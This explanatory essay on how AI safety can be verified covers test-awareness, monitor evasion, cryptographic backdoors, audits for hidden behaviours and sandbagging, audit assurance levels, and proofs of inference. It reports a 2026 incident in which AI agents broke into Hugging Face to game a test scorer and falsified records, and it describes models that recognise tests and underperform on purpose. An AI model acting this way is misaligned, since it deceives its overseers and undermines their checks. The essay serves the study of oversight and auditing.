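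Asking a model afterwards whether it recognized a test isn't conclusive either, since the question may prompt an idea the model hadn't considered. Another approach is to look at the model's internal activity. In each of the six models examined in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier applied to this activity, given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, ranked the test prompt higher more than 70% of the time. This shows that the models contain information that helps distinguish the two, but they may not use it. Test prompts are often worded differently, and internal activity reflects wording of every kind, so the classifier may be detecting those differences in wording.

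Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. Donnelly and colleagues cite studies in which models that mentioned a test often behaved more safely, and others in which adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers. But if awareness changes behaviour, a good result is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. The stricter check from the earlier arithmetic passes 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, so a pass raises a person's estimate that a model is safe from 50% to 83%. If half of the unsafe models recognised the check and then passed it as often as safe ones do, it would pass 57.5% of unsafe models, and a pass would raise the estimate only to 62%.

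Testers can recover some of what they lose if they can read the model's reasoning and see why it behaved well. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In its document for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well people and software can monitor those steps, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI also says that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions.

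OpenAI also gives reasons not to overstate this. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and overall Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. That last result is encouraging, but tests of behaviour are harder to interpret when the model's reasoning is less informative. Several safety researchers told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending its design until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

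### Planted behaviour that questioning can't find

More and better tests might solve the problems described so far. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that they would not solve the problem of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when an input contains a secret trigger. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm plants a backdoor and then sells customers a small change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

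The proof relies on digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key mark a message in a way that others can check but can't forge. The argument runs like this:

1. The dishonest firm starts with a normal classifier that approves or refuses loans.
2. It adds a hidden check for a valid signature within the input. If there is one, the model gives whatever answer the firm wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original.
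3. The bank can find the backdoor by questioning the model only if it finds an input on which the two versions differ.
4. Such an input has to contain a valid signature, so finding one amounts to forging a signature.
5. If forging signatures takes more computation than anyone can perform, so does finding the backdoor.

Asking the model more questions won't reveal the backdoor, because finding it would take more questions than any computer could ask. Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to build versions that survive it.

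A bank that could inspect the model's inner workings might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues have a stronger proof that covers this case, but only for two simple types of model. In that proof, the dishonest firm follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers that start it off. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, nobody can efficiently tell the resulting model from an honest one, even with a full description of it and its training data. The proof doesn't cover the much larger networks used as foundation models.

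*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that some attackers have less power. Suppose an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which mark whether each example should trigger the hidden behaviour. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a trigger that is too hard for such a defender to learn. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, the defender could learn to detect every backdoor that worked.

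Kaneko's result does not undermine Goldwasser's, because the dishonest firm in Goldwasser's paper controls the training itself. Kaneko's result also assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest thing to get. The two papers suggest that outsiders who slip material into the training data are a more manageable threat than a dishonest developer. Neither paper gives evidence that any developer has planted such a backdoor in a commercial model. But ruling one out requires more than the model's answers, such as evidence about who trained it and how.

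### Looking inside, and hunting for secrets

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity, which could in principle reveal things that the model's answers conceal. To check whether their methods work, researchers train models to hide information that the researchers already know. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), for example, describes models that conceal a keyword, an instruction or the user's gender.

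Donnelly and colleagues tested whether interpretability methods can detect evaluation awareness, a model's belief that it is being tested. They trained a model from the Chinese developer Alibaba on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. They also trained it in a way that discouraged it from discussing tests in its reasoning. The researchers then used three families of interpretability methods to try to predict the sign from the model's activity before it appeared. None consistently did better than chance.

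The sign doesn't reliably show what the model recognised, so the methods may be somewhat better than they looked. When its instructions identified it as one of the fictional models, the model marked 99.7% of the questions from a well-known exam-style test, but only 5% of those from a standard test of harmful requests. It marked 15% of ordinary conversations. In one test of conduct as an agent, it almost never produced the sign, even when the researchers told it that it was being evaluated. Still, most of the tests it did recognise were obvious, and methods that can't detect that recognition are unlikely to work on subtler cases yet.

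In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of hidden behaviours. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring a country, and not to admit to it. An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

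With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. It reliably found behaviours that show up in everyday answers, such as flattery, the kind of fault ordinary tests can find. It did best, at 58.0%, when it used a tool that had another model write many varied prompts for it. Interpretability tools raised success from about 40% to 47% on one of the easier groups of models, but overall they did worse than the best methods that only question the model. One tool meant to push the model towards honesty lowered success to 22%.

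Those auditors had a generous ten guesses, and there was something to find in every model. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so she also has to avoid flagging models that have nothing hidden. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included this difficulty. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did worse on certain tests than they could, and another team tried to identify them. At first the second team classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three models that were not underperforming on purpose. When it was allowed to retrain the models, it classified two correctly, still below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

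Five models and one team are too few to estimate an error rate, and the first team had trained its models to escape detection. The exercise did produce one useful method, which is to retrain a model on a single correct example from a test. This brought out the full ability of the models that had been deliberately underperforming, but it sometimes improved the others too, so it is better for measuring what a model can do than for detecting deliberate underperformance.

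These studies make it possible to estimate how much a clean audit should reduce suspicion of a model. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an auditor finds 58% of such behaviours, as the best tool did, and never reports one that isn't there. If she finds nothing, the chance falls to about 30%. With ordinary conversation alone, which found 35.5%, it falls only to 39%. Both estimates are optimistic because AuditBench gave the investigator ten guesses and a guarantee that there was something to find.

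## Independent audits of developers

An independent auditor examines the developer as well as its model. The developer gives her access that outsiders lack, so she can investigate the other versions of the model used internally, the security of the computers that store it, and what managers do when a test goes badly. Even a perfect test of the model would not reveal these things. If the arrangement is sound, she gains nothing from a favourable verdict.

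*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sets out a detailed plan for such audits. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party work that verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". Verifying means checking whether a claim is true, such as how much computing power a training run used, while evaluating means judging how good something is. An audit needs both, since a company could keep every promise in a safety policy that is too weak. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess models, such as the non-profit METR, and may benefit if demand for audits grows.

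### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing whole companies mainly because an accurate assessment of one model can still give a wrong picture of its developer. Developers run many models at once, and an internal research model may have fewer restrictions than the public chatbot. An engineer can also loosen a filter or connect a new tool a week after the auditor leaves. Safeguards that work on single requests can fail when someone splits a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts. If a developer defends its public service well but stores the model carelessly, a thief can copy the model and run it without any safeguards.

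An auditor has to examine the developer's hardware and management as well as its models. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run that the developer did not disclose. Interviews can show whether staff follow the written rules for releasing a model, or whether managers press the safety team to approve it early.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They leave out gradual economic changes, so such an audit would not address job losses, one of the public's main worries about AI.

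### What auditors need to see

| Type of access | What the auditor can examine |
|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to her questions |
| Grey-box | Some of its workings as well, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities behind its answers |
| White-box | All its internal activity, its numerical settings and its design |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs, versions without safeguards, and the organisation's own records |

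Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that questioning a model isn't enough. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An auditor who can only ask questions sees how the model responds to the inputs she thought of. She has little basis for predicting how it will respond to others.
2. If she has the model's numerical settings, she can calculate which changes to an input would push it towards a forbidden answer, which is much faster than guessing. She can also retrain it briefly to see whether hidden abilities emerge.
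3. If she has the training data and documents, she can trace a failure to its cause and judge whether the developer's remedy addresses it.
4. An auditor who lacks all this and finds no fault has therefore produced only weak evidence that there is none.

White-box access may help less than this suggests, at least for now. In the AuditBench experiments, interpretability tools did worse overall than the best methods that only question the model. The argument for access to the company's records is stronger, because questioning the model can't uncover a bad test result that the company kept to itself.

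At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as any customer, and they rarely had more than a few weeks. Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes, without telling evaluators, updated a model in the middle of an evaluation or switched them to a weaker version when servers were busy. Evaluators then can't be sure which model their results describe.

### Four levels of assurance

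Audits differ greatly in how much they take on trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident readers can be in the auditor's conclusion. AAL-3 is not a better grade for the developer than AAL-1, because a thorough audit might establish with little doubt that the developer's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors assume | Rough cost |
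|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Questioning several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | That most of what the company tells them is true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and past incidents; interviews across departments | That the areas they sample are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
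| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All this, plus tamper-evident records, inspections of hardware, surprise visits and several independent teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

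At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. She would notice dangerous abilities that standard methods reveal and obvious gaps in the company's documents. At AAL-2, she would repeat some of the company's own tests to see whether it ran them as described, and check that the model she is examining is the one customers use. This can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but probably not a determined fraud.

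Auditors at AAL-3 could confirm that the company hadn't hidden a major training run. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues compare it to inspections under arms-control treaties and suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved by January 2026. One of the first examples was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. The most capable models deserve closer scrutiny because they are the newest and least understood, and a mistake about them could do the most harm. Cost is a weak objection even to AAL-2 for companies that earn hundreds of millions of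 dollars a year.

Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 wouldn't do much to reassure someone who doubts a developer's integrity, because the auditors largely assume that the company isn't hiding anything. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some fields wouldn't count AAL-1 work as an audit. Audits at both levels are still worth having, because they can catch honest mistakes and carelessness, and the break-ins of 2026 suggest that developers are prone to both.

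Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-4, and AAL-3 looks very difficult. In January 2026, the paper estimated that AAL-3 audits would be possible no earlier than early 2027 and AAL-4 audits no earlier than late 2027, and only if heavy investment began soon. The hardest problem is knowing that the auditor has seen everything that matters, since an employee could switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry a model out of the building on a USB stick. Rewards for whistleblowers and strict accounts of how the company uses its computing power would help.

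Auditors often need the same evidence that companies most need to protect. Cryptographic checks might eventually let a company prove some facts without revealing its secrets. Because AI systems change often, auditors would also need to monitor them continuously. They could work permanently in developers' offices, as inspectors do at nuclear power plants in the United States.

### Certificates for buyers

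An assurance level describes how thorough an audit was. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca et al., 2026) argues for a certificate that shows buyers how good the system itself is. Its argument starts from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't distinguish good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims, so a firm that spends money on safety gets no reward for it. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture-capital investors in which 73% thought companies with responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

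Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose that an independent body assess AI systems in actual use, including the people and procedures around them, and award tiered certificates. The lowest tier would rely mostly on evidence that careful companies already collect. Higher tiers would require evidence that the system benefits people, for example by improving their access to a service. They compared ten existing laws, standards and labels and found none that requires such evidence. They hope that certificates will spread as SOC 2, a standard for protecting customers' data, did. No law made SOC 2 compulsory, but large customers began to require it before buying.

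A certificate of this kind suits a hospital's diagnostic tool better than a foundation model, because the hospital can measure whether the tool improves patients' health. Evidence of benefit is much harder to define for a chatbot that people use for everything from homework to legal advice. The proposal also includes a minimum standard on risk, because a model could help millions of people while its developer stored it so carelessly that criminals could steal it.

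The two proposals could work together. Whoever certified the hospital's tool would need to know about the foundation model inside it. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too.

### The outside investigation of August 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two were from METR, and the third was from the non-profit Redwood Research, working under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices.

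The team had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including their unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. The team also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, though the team used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, lists the questions that the agreement with OpenAI excluded.

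| Question | What the investigators could say |
|---|---|
| How many agents were involved? | About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack |
| Why did they attack? | Mainly to learn how the automatic scorer for their test worked, so that they could fool it |
| Did they falsify records? | More than 7% of the records contained faked output, all from small experiments |
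| How well did OpenAI's safeguards work? | Outside the agreement |
| How far did the break-in go? | Outside the agreement |
| Will OpenAI's remedies work? | Outside the agreement |

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. An audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed that model.

The team was able to check whether OpenAI had given them enough evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records. When the team reported that these might be incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, which partly overlapped with the first. The team then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. They concluded that their records included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

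By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the messages, and OpenAI copied the messages a day later. The three researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered them but couldn't rule it out. They also couldn't read so many long records in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found several mistakes in its analysis and couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

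OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, and it could remove any non-public information from the report except a general account of the terms. The researchers wrote that, apart from cases they pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. That statement makes the redactions better than ordinary ones, because it comes from people who saw the full text. But METR depends on developers to invite it back. The researchers admitted that concern about discouraging future invitations had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

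A fuller inquiry would examine why the agents behaved as they did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. It says this could take weeks or months. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* suggested giving investigators the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has in plane crash investigations, and passing legislation to compel companies if necessary.

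### What laws and promises now require

The United States' closest thing to a national commitment to independent audits is the White House accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers: each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an independent outsider assess whether both work, and make a committee of independent directors responsible for ensuring that the company fixes any problems. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It doesn't name auditors or set detailed standards for what they must test.

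In June 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a law that sets up a pilot programme for independent organisations to assess whether AI systems meet the state's safety and governance objectives. Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 also concern outside auditing or verification. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the auditors to accounting firms, except that they check safety procedures and legal compliance instead of accounts.

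The first draft of AB 1405, from 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, where people could report misconduct. The first draft of SB 813 would let the attorney general choose private bodies to certify models and give certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad legal protection in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

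Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice must obtain independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. While evaluators are scarce, that condition could excuse many developers from the requirement.

The most ambitious promises concern embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei pledged in September to bring them into Anthropic, and Sam Altman soon endorsed the idea for OpenAI. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

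OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. Two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the dismissed employees reported that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders. Auditors above AAL-1 rely heavily on interviews, and frightened staff will tell them less, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

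OpenAI has since signed agreements with four evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, the evaluators can see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible.

- **Apollo Research** will assess whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice.
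- **METR** will examine alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training to help find and fix faults.

This access is much deeper than most evaluators had a year earlier, and in places it exceeds what AAL-2 requires. But each evaluator has a limited task, and none is auditing the whole company. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will therefore be closer to a consultant than an auditor, and shouldn't later judge training that it helped to improve.

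The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would place outside evaluators inside leading developers. OpenAI supports it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Bogen, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, asks what happens when evaluators find a problem, and argues that they can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. An audit that finds a problem has little effect if the developer can release the model anyway, so a law would also need to specify which findings delay a release and who can enforce the delay.

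### Enron and the choice of auditor

Enron's independent auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's largest accounting firms, yet it approved accounts that concealed enormous debts before Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen was checking arrangements it had helped to design and risked losing both fees if it upset its client.

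Letting developers choose which audit reports to publish can weaken audits even if every auditor is honest. The check described earlier passes 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, so a pass raises a person's estimate that a model is safe from 50% to 83%. Suppose a developer quietly hires three such auditors, whose errors are independent, and publishes only one favourable report. An unsafe model now has about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of passing at least once, and a safe model almost always does. The published pass therefore raises the estimate only to 67%. If developers had to announce every audit before it began, readers could see that two reports were missing.

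After Enron, Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could do for their clients and created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. But the board's inspectors have repeatedly found carelessness and box-ticking. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the AI auditors, though her own firm sells AI assurance and might benefit from stricter entry requirements.

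Someone other than the developer could also pay for audits. Insurers could, and they have reason to want accurate audits because they lose money if an auditor understates a risk. Or a regulator could collect a levy from all developers and assign the auditors. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on which arrangement works best, so they recommend research instead of choosing one. METR's experience suggests that changing who pays won't be enough, because even an unpaid investigator needs the developer's permission to come back unless it has a legal right of access.

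### Too few auditors and too many secrets

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR has 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, but it is part of a government. Many other experts own shares in the companies that need auditing.

A small market also makes it hard for auditors to be financially independent. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question if a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audited six frontier developers and did nothing else would get about 17% of its fees from each if they paid equally. Other work would reduce that share, but the specialists who understand these models best are the least likely to have other work.

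Large accounting and security firms could supply staff for audits and form teams with specialists, and universities have many researchers with suitable skills. Training them takes time, however. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are developing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A law that immediately required thorough audits of every developer would probably produce many shallow ones. Legislators could avoid this by starting with the few most advanced companies.

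Developers can reasonably worry that auditors might leak their secrets. Companies already manage this risk when they let a potential buyer examine their accounts. Auditors can work on the developer's premises using monitored computers, sign confidentiality agreements and divide the most sensitive material among themselves. If a developer still refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a developer could get a better report by withholding the worst evidence.

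### Volkswagen and the meaning of a pass

The public thinks that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance. Accountants call this difference the "expectations gap". The gap could be wider for AI, since "AAL-2" sounds like a grade and few people will know what it leaves out. An auditor can reduce the confusion by publishing a short summary of the audit's scope, assumptions and level of assurance, though many readers may still see only a headline that the company passed. Brundage and colleagues also want the auditor's conclusion to expire automatically when the developer makes an important change to the system.

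In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars could detect an official emissions test and reduce pollution during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The tests measured the right gases correctly, yet the cars passed them for years. University researchers helped expose the deception by measuring exhaust while driving the cars on ordinary roads.

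An AAL-1 audit would be vulnerable to the same trick, because the auditor sees the system mostly during tests and relies on the company's word for the rest. An AAL-2 auditor would check that customers get the same model that was tested, but that check would not have caught Volkswagen, whose customers got the same cars that regulators tested. An AAL-3 audit would have a better chance of catching a deliberate scheme, because auditors could read internal messages and question any engineer.

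Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised the emissions test, so there was a plan for investigators to discover. But a foundation model may learn during training to recognise tests without anyone intending it, which is harder to investigate because there would be no incriminating messages and nobody who could confess. To detect this, auditors would have to compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its behaviour in real use, which the developer holds and which contain users' private conversations.

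## Technical proof: cryptography, secure hardware and open models

An auditor can examine a developer's private records only if the developer trusts her with them, and the public then has to trust her account of what she saw. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) looked for ways to reduce the trust needed on both sides. (Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI at the time, later led the plan for frontier audits.) They wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that others can check against evidence. The developer has to prove such claims to people who don't trust it, without revealing secrets it has good reason to keep.

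A chatbot's customer sees only the text of its replies, so she can't easily check that it runs the model its developer advertises. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money at her expense: it could switch to a smaller model when demand is high, store the model's numbers less precisely, ignore the start of a long conversation, or reuse an old answer to a similar question. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) also points out that a smaller model is cheaper to run. These savings are a motive to cheat, but they don't show that any particular developer does. *zkComposer* (2026) observes that users could rerun the model to check if they had its weights, the numerical settings that training produces. But most leading developers keep their weights secret, and few customers own a computer that could run such a model.

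### Proving which model ran

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, built what they believe was the first such system designed for large language models. They imagined police testing a chatbot for illegal output while its owner doctors the answers. Their method works roughly like this:

1. The developer computes a short code from the model's weights and publishes it. This code is a commitment. It reveals nothing about the weights, but the developer can't later find different weights that match it.
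2. A user sends a prompt. The developer runs the model and keeps the intermediate results.
3. The user's software asks random mathematical questions about the calculation. If any step didn't follow from the committed weights and the prompt, the developer will almost certainly fail to answer.
4. The software checks the answers against the commitment without ever seeing the weights.

A few random questions are enough because errors in arithmetic are hard to hide from them. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose someone claims that multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. A checker picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and calculates the following:

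- From the claimed result, 19 × 3 + 22 × 5 = 167 and 43 × 3 + 51 × 5 = 384.
- From the second matrix, 5 × 3 + 6 × 5 = 45 and 7 × 3 + 8 × 5 = 61.
- From the first matrix and those two numbers, 1 × 45 + 2 × 61 = 167 and 3 × 45 + 4 × 61 = 379.

The first and last lines would match if the claim were true, but they differ, so it is false. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes a trillion small multiplications, while this check takes 300 million. If the checker draws each random number from two billion possibilities, the chance that a false result passes is at most one in two billion. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate versions of this idea that work even when the checker can't see the matrices. For steps that aren't simple arithmetic, such as exponentials, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

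The table below shows how long such proofs take. A token is a word or part of a word. The 2025 figure comes from *DiFR* (2025). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes both 2026 systems, Solberg's own Sable and Anthropic's rival FlashProve.

| System | Model | Tokens per proof | Time per proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | LLaMA-2, 13 billion weights | 2,048 | 803 seconds | Yes |
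| Chen and colleagues' compiler, 2025 | LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 1 | About 2,646 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 1,024 | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | No |

Per token, Sable is about 17 times faster than zkLLM on a model more than twice as large, though it runs on a newer chip and doesn't hide the weights. FlashProve handles a far larger model, but by default each proof covers 1,024 tokens and checks only the one output token that follows them. It can check every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. It doesn't check the random choices that chatbots normally make between possible next words, and a reply the provider has cut short still passes the check.

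A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including those random choices and the point where the model stopped. But each proof reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public, or auditors the developer trusts.

Some published estimates of proving time are unreliable. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that zkLLM would take 23 days to commit to a model and 18 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens. The estimate multiplies both of zkLLM's times by 2,000. But a developer commits to a model only once, which took Sun and colleagues 986 seconds, and one of their proofs covers 2,048 tokens. Since a model can process a finished reply in a single pass, proving it should take closer to 15 minutes than 18 days. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) repeats another popular figure, 150 seconds per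 token for a model with 8 billion weights. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* traces that figure to a preprint that used one processor core and didn't describe its experimental setup.

Proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one most services run. Commercial services calculate with rounded decimals, and the results can vary with the chip and with how many requests it handles at once. Proof systems need exact whole numbers, so their builders first convert the model. Sable's converted version of Qwen2.5 ranks the same next token highest as the original at only 86% of positions. The mismatch probably matters less than that figure suggests, because many sentences can continue in several good ways. On two newer Qwen models, the converted versions scored within two points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But a proof about the converted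 model doesn't establish anything definite about the original's replies, so the developer would have to serve the converted model and auditors would have to test that version.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, still calls such systems early-stage infrastructure. That fairly describes their readiness for everyday use, but progress since 2024 suggests that cost won't rule them out for long.

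### Checking a sample

Solberg puts the price of proving a 4,096-token request with Sable at 6.4 cents. Proving the request takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. Song gives a ratio of 71 to 93 for FlashProve, measured against a different service. If a service handled 1.2 billion requests a week, proving them all at 6.4 cents each would cost about $77 million a week, and proving requests to leading models would probably cost more.

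A service doesn't need to prove every reply. Suppose it secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of requests, and a checker demands proofs for 1,000 past replies chosen at random. The chance that none of them came from the cheaper model is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, and the proofs would cost $64. The service mustn't know in advance which replies the checker will choose, and it must face a penalty when it can't produce a proof. If both conditions hold, cost is a weak reason to offer no proofs.

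Checkers can also sample parts of the calculation behind a single reply. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of the calculation. The checker picks one value in the final layer and tests whether it follows from the values that feed into it. She then picks one of those values at random and repeats the test, layer by layer, until she reaches the input. This method cuts the provider's extra work from minutes to milliseconds.

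This gives a weaker guarantee. In experiments by Anchuri and colleagues, the test always detected when the provider had substituted a model that behaved very differently. It also detected the natural ways they tried to fake the values. A more sophisticated forgery might pass, and the method isn't designed to catch a model that behaves almost like the right one. It also reveals some of the model's internal values.

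Song proposes a version that hides them and works with services as they run now, including their use of decimals. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation every time and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make each proof take about 6.6 times the resources. The system's performance is reported in a preprint by Song, an independent researcher. Full proofs have so far covered only small models.

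### Secure hardware

Some processors have a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. This is an isolated area that even the computer's owner can't easily read or alter. With it, a user can check a remote service as follows:

1. The chip maker puts a secret key inside each chip and publishes a way to recognise signatures made with it.
2. The service loads its software and model into the enclave. The chip calculates a fingerprint of them, a short code that changes if anything in them changes.
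3. The chip signs the fingerprint with its secret key. This step is called remote attestation.
4. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with one that she has reason to accept, for example from an auditor's report.
5. The device encrypts her request so that only the software in that enclave can read it.

The chip runs the model normally, so attestation takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof. In a test that Brundage and colleagues cited in 2020, training a small image model took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data in an enclave and 12.3 minutes outside it. At that time, only general-purpose processors had enclaves. Some AI chips now have similar protection, but Song notes that this approach doesn't extend to Google's and Amazon's own AI chips.

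The user has to trust the chip maker instead of the service. If somebody steals the maker's keys, or the maker cheats, a signed report can describe software that never ran. Researchers have also found ways to break the isolation of some enclaves. These attacks matter more for AI services than for phones, because the company under suspicion has the chips in its own building and can take as long as it likes to attack them.

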